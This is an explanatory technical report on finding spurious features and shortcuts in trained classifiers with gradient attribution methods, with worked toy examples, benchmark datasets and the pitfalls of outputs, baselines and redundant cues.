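# Finding spurious features in a trained classifier with gradient attribution, without labelled examples of them

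## What it means for a trained classifier to rely on a spurious feature

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which developers fit to thousands of examples with known answers. Sometimes those examples contain a pattern that predicts the answer but has nothing to do with the task, and the network learns to use it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a well-known case from radiology. A network built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to respond to a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, so it indicated which hospital had taken the X-ray and therefore how common pneumonia was there.

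Gradient attribution is one way to look for spurious features in a trained network. It uses derivatives to estimate how strongly each part of an input, such as a pixel or word, influences the output. A person then judges whether the high-scoring parts should matter. Finding a spurious feature is harder when nobody knows beforehand what it is.

The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into predicted probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. For example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A network that processes text first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and does all further computation on those numbers.

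A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious feature. A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed.

### Correlation, use and irrelevance

People often confuse three claims about a feature: that it correlates with the label in the data, that the model uses it, and that it has no meaningful connection to the task. Each can be true without the other two.

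Correlation on its own turns up in sentiment analysis. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a pipeline that proposes surface patterns in text, keeps those that correlate with a label, and then edits each pattern out to see whether the classifier's output moves. On two collections of film reviews they found word patterns that raised the odds of a particular label about fivefold. They had enough examples to test 13 of these on BERT, a language model from 2018, and BERT relied on none of them. Nor are the words irrelevant, since praise goes with a positive label because praise is what the label measures. (The edits had to leave the review's sentiment intact, so a model that reads sentiment from many words at once would hardly react to losing one. The result does not mean that BERT ignores sentiment words in general.)

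The same pipeline gives another example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second have ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, yet neither BERT nor its successor RoBERTa used this pattern. RoBERTa also ignored three other contradiction patterns that BERT did use. Both models had the same training data, so an auditor could not have determined from the data alone, for example by counting words, which shortcuts each model used.

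A classifier can be right to use a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself. For example, suppose "not" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews ("not bad", "not good"). A competent classifier still has to use the word to tell "not good" from "good".

A classifier can also rely on a feature when the data at hand no longer show its correlation with the class. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training images of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. No carton image in the validation set has one, so a search for correlations there would have missed this one. When they laid a similar watermark over every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose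 by 40 points.

A spurious feature is irrelevant to the task but correlated with the label in the training data. If a photo agency's logo is stamped at random on half the images of every class, it is irrelevant but does not predict the label, so it is not a spurious feature, and a well-trained model ignores it. Even when a feature is spurious, a particular model may or may not use it as a shortcut.

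### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held out from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that these examples often contain the same spurious correlation, and accuracy then stays high for the wrong reason. If the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on 95% of the images, a model that follows only the shortcut scores 95%.

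Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, compares two models that classify images as cats or dogs. The models make similar predictions on 50 test images, but on a second collection, one model labels almost every image a dog. Every cat in that model's training data had a watermark in the corner, as did every cat in the first test set. The difference showed up only on the second collection because its images had no watermarks.

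A model that relies on a spurious feature can be more accurate on data from the same source as its training set than a model that does not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the label indicates whether the digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9. A random quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses shape can score at most 75%. The digits are red or green, and the colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. A model that uses colour therefore scores about 85% on fresh data from the same source, so a developer who picks the more accurate model will pick the one that uses colour. Standard training did produce a model that relied on colour, which scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on a test set in which colour agrees with the label only 10% of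 the time. A network given the digits in grey scored about 73% on both.

Sometimes the test data happen to break the correlation, and low accuracy then gives a hint. ResNet-50 correctly classified 48% of the ImageNet carton images without the watermark, compared with 76% of images across all classes. But a low score on one class could have many causes, and a watermark is not an obvious one.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious

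It would be convenient if some sufficiently clever calculation could pick out the spurious features. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that inputs and labels do not contain the information, and they used a version of Colored MNIST to do it. The data look like this:

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
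| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

Two different processes can produce this table. In the first, the digit's shape determines the label, correctly 75% of the time, and someone then colours the digit to match the label in 85% of cases on average, so colour is spurious. In the second, colour determines the label, correctly 85% of the time, and someone then picks a digit shape to match the label in 75% of cases, so shape is spurious. Both processes put 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the data in the top row, and the other rows match as well. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that for any data of this kind, another process produces exactly the same distribution with a different set of spurious features.

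They also built the second dataset, MCOLOR, and trained models on both. Models from standard training relied on colour each time, so on test data with the correlation reversed, their accuracy was 14.5% on Colored MNIST and 80.1% on MCOLOR. EIIL, a method that tries to guess which hidden sub-population each example came from, scored 67.2% on Colored MNIST and 17.8% on MCOLOR. Neither method had identified the spurious feature. Each has a built-in preference that happens to suit one of the datasets. A method given the true sub-populations did well on both.

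A trained network is computed from its training data, so its weights and gradients cannot establish whether a feature is spurious any more than the data can. Pretrained weights add information from elsewhere, but not about what the task's owner wants the label to mean. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates this limit for methods that probe a classifier by editing its inputs, for example by swapping the background of a photograph. These methods get past the limit by relying on an outside judgement that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged.

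So deciding whether a feature is spurious requires knowledge of the task. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out that it takes domain expertise to know that a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. Experts may still disagree, partly because they call correlations spurious for different reasons. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found four such reasons: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it fails to carry over to new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. Very few of the papers used a formal causal definition.

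A feature can be spurious on one of these grounds but not on another. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so a model that predicts tides from brightness uses a correlation that a statistician would call spurious, but it might work well for years. "No meaningful connection to the task" is a version of the relevance ground, and it does not settle borderline cases like this one.

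### What an auditor has without labelled examples

This report considers a situation that Adebayo and colleagues describe, in which an engineer receives a trained ResNet-50 that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag in the images, but she doesn't know this. She can compute the model's logits and gradients for any input, and she has a stock of X-rays, perhaps with diagnoses attached. Once the search turns up a suspected feature, she or a radiologist can look at it and judge whether the model should rely on it.

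She has no group labels to show which images contain the tag, no outlines drawn around the tags, and no list of named concepts ("hospital tag", "scanner type") to test one by one. "Unsupervised" here means that these three things are missing. An unsupervised method can still use ordinary class labels. In UNMASK, for instance, a language model proposes patterns from unlabelled texts, and a statistical filter then uses the class labels to discard most of them.

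| What the auditor knows about the spurious feature | What that looks like in practice | Unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Its value for every input | A record of the background of each bird photograph | no |
| Where it sits in the input | An outline around each hospital tag | no |
| Its name or type | "Check whether the model uses watermarks" | no |
| Nothing, but class labels are available | X-rays with diagnoses | yes |
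| Nothing, and there are no class labels | X-rays alone | yes |

A method meant to work without group labels can easily end up using them by accident, usually when somebody tunes it. Lin and colleagues note that one popular repair method finds its difficult examples without group labels but needs a small validation set with such labels to choose its settings. Li and colleagues compared several repair methods that infer the shortcut themselves, and used group labels to decide when to stop training each one. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but group labels are rarely available in practice, as Delzer and Bender stress, so results obtained this way may overstate how well a method would perform without them.

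### The test beds and worst-group accuracy

To test whether a detection method works, researchers need models whose likely shortcut they already know. They repeatedly use the same few datasets for this purpose.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Rarest combination in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 images |
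| CelebA hair colour | blond or dark hair | gender | blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 images |
| Colored MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green | colour against the label: about 15% |
| UrbanCars | city car or country car | background; a second object | both against the label: 0.25% |
| MNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation words | entailment with a negation word: 1,521 of 206,175 pairs |

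Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. In the test set, half the birds of each class are on water and half on land. UrbanCars, by Li and colleagues, is built the same way but adds a second cue. Each car appears in front of a city or country scene, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

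The correlations in CelebA and MNLI arose unintentionally. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that in CelebA's training set of celebrity photographs, 24.2% of the women are blond but only 2.0% of the men. In MNLI, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are associated with the contradiction label because the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use them when writing contradictions.

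*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) also introduced HANS, a stress test for MNLI models that is designed to catch those that judge by word overlap and similar rules of thumb. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it. Guessing scores 50% on HANS, and in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments an ordinary BERT scored 52.4% and RoBERTa 74.5%.

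For most of the other datasets the standard measure is worst-group accuracy. A group is the set of inputs that share one class and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. Suppose a model gives these results on 1,000 images:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbirds on water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
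| waterbirds on land | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| landbirds on land | 475 | 472 | 99.4% |
| landbirds on water | 25 | 13 | 52.0% |

Its average accuracy is 965 out of 1,000, or 96.5%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

Real models look much like this. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured average and worst-group test accuracies of 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MNLI. These figures are for ResNet-50 and BERT in 2019, but the datasets are still in regular use in 2026. On the training data, the same models were at least 99.9% accurate even in their worst group. They had fitted the few exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones, so an auditor who checked training accuracy group by group would see nothing wrong.

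Worst-group accuracy has several weaknesses. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so the 41.1% figure has a standard error of nearly four points. When a dataset has two shortcuts, as UrbanCars does, the worst group is usually the one where both mislead, and its accuracy doesn't show how much the classifier relies on each. Li and colleagues therefore also report how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, and when only the second object is. A low score is also indirect evidence of reliance, because a group can be hard simply because it is rare. A direct test is to change the background behind the same bird and see whether the output changes. Finally, computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so researchers can use it to grade a detection method on a benchmark, but the engineer with the knee X-rays cannot compute it for her own model.

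## Computing attribution scores from gradients

The engineer with the knee X-rays can compute gradients with the same software that trains neural networks. The software runs a backward pass, which starts from one output and applies the chain rule back through the layers to get the derivative of that output with respect to every input value. One backward pass covers all the pixels of an image or all the words of a review.

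An attribution score is a number representing how much one part of an input contributed to one prediction, and an attribution map is all the scores for one input, laid out over that input. To compute scores from gradients, the auditor chooses which output to differentiate, which method to apply, which baseline to compare the input with (if the method needs one), and how to combine the many derivatives for each word. Depending on these choices, the same word in the same review can score 0, 0.2 or 0.8.

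Suppose a sentiment classifier looks at only two words in a film review: "dull", with a weight of −2, and "Freeman", with a weight of +5. The actor's name is the shortcut. The logit for "positive" is

−2 × dull + 5 × Freeman,

where each word counts as 1 if the review contains it and 0 if not. The logit for "negative" is always 0. A review with both words has a positive logit of 3, which softmax turns into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. So the classifier is confident that somebody who called the film dull liked it.

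### Which output to differentiate

An auditor can differentiate a class's logit, its probability, its log-probability, or the difference between two logits. In the toy classifier, the derivatives of the positive logit are the weights, −2 and 5. The derivatives of the probability p are the weights times the slope of the probability curve, p(1 − p), which is 0.045 at this point. That gives −0.090 for "dull" and 0.226 for "Freeman". For the log-probability, the factor is 1 − p, or 0.047, and the derivatives are −0.095 and 0.237.

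The gradient of a single logit, unlike the gradients of the other outputs, can change without any change in the classifier's predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that one can add any function g(x) of the input to the logits of all the classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the training loss. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

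For the toy classifier, let g be −5 × Freeman. The positive logit becomes −2 × dull and the negative logit becomes −5 × Freeman. On the review above they equal −2 and −5, which still differ by 3, so the probability is still 0.953. The new classifier also agrees with the old one on every other review. But the derivative of the positive logit with respect to "Freeman" has dropped from 5 to 0, so an auditor who looked only at that logit would wrongly conclude that the name doesn't affect the prediction.

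Log-probabilities are immune to this. If fₖ is the logit of class k, then

log pₖ = fₖ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding g to every logit adds g to the first term. It also multiplies the sum by exp(g), which adds g to the logarithm, and the two cancel. A difference of logits also stays the same, because (f₁ + g) − (f₂ + g) = f₁ − f₂. Since both quantities are unchanged at every input, their gradients are unchanged too. The table shows the derivatives for the example.

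| Output | Value | "dull" | "Freeman" | "Freeman" after adding g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logit | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Positive minus negative logit | 3 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.953 | −0.090 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Log-probability | −0.049 | −0.095 | 0.237 | 0.237 |

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made this kind of alteration to VGG19, an older image network. The altered network made the same predictions as the original, but its logit heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, more or less regardless of the class. The heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change.

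An auditor's model has probably not been sabotaged, but even ordinary models can have a large component shared by all their logits. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the logit of the predicted word is around −100. A method that divides this logit among the input words mostly divides up an arbitrary offset. The paper avoids this by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which also removes g, or by using a logit difference.

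Logit gradients from ordinary image networks still often highlight sensible regions, which is a little puzzling. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough model of what inputs of that class look like, and that training happens to make this model fairly accurate. In their tests on an 18-layer ResNet, gradients became clearer when training improved the implicit model and less clear when training worsened it. If they are right, a tidy logit map may partly reflect what a typical cat looks like, and not only how the classifier tells cats from dogs, which is what an auditor needs to know.

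The gradients of probabilities, however, nearly vanish when the model is confident. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, favour probabilities in general but make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Log-probabilities only partly solve the problem, because their gradients contain the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as p approaches 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports this problem in tracing a language model's output back to its training documents, and instead uses the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor. Log-odds depend only on p, so the shift does not affect them. With two classes, they equal the logit difference.

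With more than two classes, an auditor using a logit difference must choose which other class to compare against. For an MNLI model, "contradiction minus neutral" and "contradiction minus entailment" may have quite different gradients. Log-odds avoid this choice by comparing one class with all the others together.

Within one text, and for a single gradient, the factors p(1 − p) and 1 − p are the same for every word, so they do not change the ranking. They can change it when the auditor averages scores over many texts, because the texts on which the model is most confident then count least. Those can include texts with a strong shortcut, since a strong shortcut helps make the model confident.

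Methods that combine gradients from several inputs can also change the order within a text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words of a prompt by their scores for the same output word and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. It was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. (A single gradient could not produce that last figure, since the gradient of p is just p times the gradient of log p.)

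The evidence on which output works best is mixed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that raw logits scored worse than probabilities on a standard benchmark in all nine combinations of image dataset and classifier. That comparison used a single class's logit, so the shift problem may explain some of the gap. For two classes, the logit difference seems the safest default because it avoids the shift problem and does not shrink with the final probability.

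### Which method to apply

Write F(x) for the chosen output and xᵢ for one input value. The simplest score is the input gradient,

∂F(x)/∂xᵢ,

which costs one backward pass. It measures how fast the output would change if xᵢ changed slightly, and takes no account of how much of the feature the input contains.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Suppose the capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and somebody has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But of the final $115,000, the first investment supplies $105,000. To get this answer, multiply each gradient by the input value:

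xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ.

Gradient times input still needs only one backward pass, and partly for this reason *ABLE* (2026) uses it to compare large language models. In the toy classifier both words have the value 1, so the multiplication changes nothing. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a drawback for images. If black is 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

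#### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both scores fail when a feature has already done all it can. Suppose the review also contains "superb", with a weight of +5. The logit rises to 8, the probability curve is almost flat there, and the derivative for "Freeman" falls from 0.226 to 0.002. Differentiating the logit avoids this particular flat stretch, but units inside a network can saturate too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

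F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. As x goes from 0 to 2, F rises from 0 to 1, but it does all its rising before x reaches 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only thing the output depends on.

Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

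IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so IG is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

This is an instance of a general property called completeness: the IG scores always sum to the change in output from the baseline. The chain rule gives

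d/dα F(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

For the Freeman review, we use the probability as the output and a baseline where both words are 0. Along the straight line from the baseline to the review, the logit rises from 0 to 3 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.953, so the average slope of the probability with respect to the logit is 0.453/3 = 0.151. Multiplying this slope by the weights gives attributions of −0.302 for "dull" and 0.754 for "Freeman", which sum to the 0.453 change in probability, apart from rounding.

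Software cannot solve the integral exactly for a real network, so it adds up the gradients at m evenly spaced points, with one backward pass for each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. If the scores do not add up to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires, the sum needs more steps. In the toy example, with the gradient evaluated at the end of each step, 5 steps give a total of 0.390 and 50 steps give 0.446. This completeness check only catches numerical error, so scores that pass it can still be a poor guide to what the model relies on.

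#### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues had a different complaint about gradients, which is that the maps are noisy. They took an image and moved it a tiny distance, too little for a person to notice, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply along the way while the classification stayed correct. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

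(1/n) × Σₖ ∂F(x + noiseₖ)/∂xᵢ.

Averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of an image takes n backward passes. On the image classifier Inception v3, noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The researchers judged this by eye, and a map that looks cleaner does not necessarily reflect the model more accurately.

SmoothGrad helps with saturation only to the extent that the noise moves the input out of the flat region. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both words in the Freeman review increases the magnitude of the probability gradients, to about −0.12 and 0.31.

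#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A gradient describes change, and it has no direct relation to the size of the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted scores that break the output itself into parts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, which it treats as a quantity of "relevance", and hands it back one layer at a time. Each unit j computes a weighted sum zⱼ of the values below it, plus a constant called the bias. If unit i contributed zᵢⱼ to that sum, it receives a proportional share of unit j's relevance Rⱼ. Under the epsilon rule,

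Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ,

where ε is a small positive number that stops the shares from exploding when zⱼ is near zero. The procedure takes one backward pass.

The toy classifier's positive logit of 3 splits into (5/3) × 3 = 5 for "Freeman" and (−2/3) × 3 = −2 for "dull". With ε = 0.1, the shares are 4.84 and −1.94, which sum to 2.90 rather than 3 because ε absorbs the rest. Biases absorb relevance in the same way.

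In a ReLU network, this LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient times input as ε goes to zero, because a ReLU's output divided by its input is 1 or 0, the same as its slope. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) showed this, and Ancona and colleagues later proved it in a more general framework. The rule can therefore miss saturated features in these networks too, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding saturation. In the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, all the relevance goes to the bias, so x gets a score of zero.

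With other activation functions, the methods give different results, and LRP's are sometimes worse. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed on networks of sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio of output to input becomes enormous as the input approaches 0. The epsilon rule also covers only weighted sums. LSTMs (an older kind of text network) and transformers such as BERT also multiply computed quantities together, and LRP needs extra rules for those steps.

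| Method | Score for input value i | What it was meant to repair | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ | (the starting point) | 1 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ | blurred maps; no account of the feature's size | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | mean of ∂F/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of x | noisy maps | n, often 50 |
| IG | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × mean of ∂F/∂xᵢ from x′ to x | saturation | m, often 20–300 |
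| LRP, epsilon rule | shares of F(x), layer by layer | gradients do not add up to the output | 1 |

### Why the scores for "Freeman" differ

An auditor can also skip gradients and delete a word. Without "Freeman" the logit is −2 and the probability 0.119, a drop of 0.833. Without "dull" the logit is 5 and the probability 0.993, a rise of 0.041. Here are the scores for the probability side by side:

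| Score | "dull" | "Freeman" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without the input | −0.090 | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| IG from a zero baseline | −0.302 | 0.754 | 0.453 |
| Drop in probability on deletion | −0.041 | 0.833 | 0.793 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of slightly changing a word's strength in the full review, and it is small because the model is already nearly certain. IG starts from a review with neither word, which has a probability of 0.5, and divides the change in probability from there to the full review between the two words. Deletion measures the effect of removing one word while the other stays. When "Freeman" is removed, the probability falls well below 0.5 because "dull" remains, so "Freeman" scores higher than under IG. The deletion scores don't sum to anything meaningful, because each one starts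 from the full review.

Of the three methods, deletion is the closest to a direct test of the model's reliance on a word or patch. However, the model must run once for every word or patch, and an input with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting one word at a time can also miss a cue that another word duplicates, a problem discussed in the next section.

If the toy auditor had used the logit instead, every method in the table would have given −2 and 5. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, IG, LRP and deletion all give the same scores when the output is a linear function of the input. They also proved that outside the linear case, none of these methods can give scores that add up to the correct effect of removing every possible set of features, because one number per feature cannot capture how features interact.

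Attribution methods disagree substantially on real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a score can be interpreted only relative to the assumptions behind it, and propose that researchers report those assumptions with every heatmap.

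### Which baseline to compare with

IG scores depend on the baseline, because they divide up the difference between the classifier's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Suppose the baseline for the Freeman review is the same review without "Freeman". "Dull" is then identical in both and scores 0, while "Freeman" gets the whole difference of 0.833. Deletion is thus a special case of IG in which the baseline lacks only the deleted word.

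*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes "sequential IG", which gives each word its own baseline, the original text with only that word replaced by a mask token. By completeness, the word's score equals the change in output from masking it. This variant seems wasteful because two runs of the model would give the same number without gradients.

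Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output close to zero. For images, they use a black image. But IG multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, a black watermark will not show up in the attribution map, however heavily the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and random samples from the training data.

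For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero. No real word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. Others use the embedding of a special token:

- The mask token stands for a hidden word. BERT saw it constantly in its first stage of training, when it learned to fill in gaps. However, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, note that it does not occur when developers then train BERT on a particular classification task.
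- The padding token fills up short texts to a standard length.
- The unknown-word token replaces words outside the vocabulary.

Choosing a baseline is harder for models that only predict the next word, as most chatbots do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model trained with it, and argues that next-word models have no equivalent because they never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as an absence of information. With either as the baseline, some of the gradients along the path come from inputs on which the model's behaviour is more or less arbitrary.

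Any baseline should keep the markers that models expect at the beginning and end of a text. The sociopsychological study did this with RoBERTa, so the markers score zero and the whole difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline is divided among the words. No baseline is clearly right for text, so it is worth running two and checking whether the same words score highest.

### How to get one number per token

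The toy classifier gave each word a single input value. A real network represents each token by an embedding of several hundred numbers or more. The gradient for a token is therefore a vector of the same length, which the auditor has to reduce to one score.

The toy classifier can have embeddings too. Let "Freeman" be (2, 1) and "dull" be (0, 2), and let the model add up the embeddings of all the words and take the dot product with (3, −1). "Freeman" then contributes 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and "dull" contributes 3 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2, exactly as before. The gradient of the logit is (3, −1) for both words. The usual reductions give:

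| Reduction of the gradient vector | "dull" | "Freeman" |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 4 | 4 |
| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product with the embedding | −2 | 5 |

Only the dot product distinguishes the two words. This score, the gradient times the input summed over the embedding's dimensions, estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Its sign shows which class the word supports.

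The L2 norm of the gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a token's embedding in the most effective direction. It depends on the token's position in the text as much as on the word there, and in a model that only adds up its word embeddings, it is the same at every position. In BERT, the gradient at each position depends on all the words, so norms differ between tokens. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in BERT and found the L2 norm the most useful score for exposing them. The reason is not obvious from the formulas, so it is worth testing attribution methods as well as deriving them.

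The mean is the hardest to justify. It measures how the classifier responds when every number in the embedding is raised by the same amount. Those numbers have no common meaning, so positive and negative derivatives cancel more or less at random.

For IG, a token's score should be the sum over its embedding dimensions, because any other reduction breaks completeness. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does this for two language models, Qwen2.5 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). It differentiates the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a worse one, which the shift does not affect, and uses only five steps for text. Removing the tokens with the highest positive scores weakened the models' preference for the better answer, and removing the most negative tokens strengthened it. The signs were therefore informative, although five steps are probably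 too few for completeness to hold closely. If the tokenizer has split a name into several pieces, the auditor can also add their signed scores.

A pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and Sundararajan and colleagues sum the IG scores over the three. For plain gradients on ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by taking absolute values, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. They also cap the scores at the 99th percentile before drawing a map, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest look black. An auditor should use the uncapped scores for any later calculations.

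## Why gradient scores can point at the wrong feature

Attribution scores can mislead an auditor even when they are computed without numerical error. A shortcut can score zero, and a part of the input unrelated to the label can score as high as the real evidence.

### Redundant cues

In the toy classifier, one word carried the whole shortcut. Suppose instead that reviews give the actor's full name, and that either "Morgan" or "Freeman" is enough for a positive prediction. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the two words, coded as 1 or 0 as before, and let the output be

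f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

A classifier could compute its output as 1 − ReLU(1 − m − f), where m is 1 if a review contains "Morgan" and 0 otherwise, and f does the same for "Freeman". The output is then 0 with neither word and 1 with either or both. On a review with both words, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so a slight change to m or f has no effect and both gradients are 0. Deleting either word alone also leaves the output at 1. An auditor who checked the words one at a time would conclude that the name is irrelevant, but deleting both changes the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network of this kind in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show that gradients and deletion can fail together.

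IG handles this case if the baseline contains neither word. As in the earlier example with one input, each gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each word scores 0.5. But if the baseline contains "Freeman", the output is 1 along the whole path and both words score 0.

The auditor can also delete words in groups. But a review of 200 words has 19,900 pairs, so in practice the auditor has to guess which words to delete together.

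IG has trouble with the opposite case, in which two cues work only together. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂), which is large only if both inputs are. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9 and a baseline of zero, x₂ is the smaller value along the whole path, so IG assigns the full 0.9 to x₂ and nothing to x₁. Deletion does better here because removing either input reduces the output to 0.

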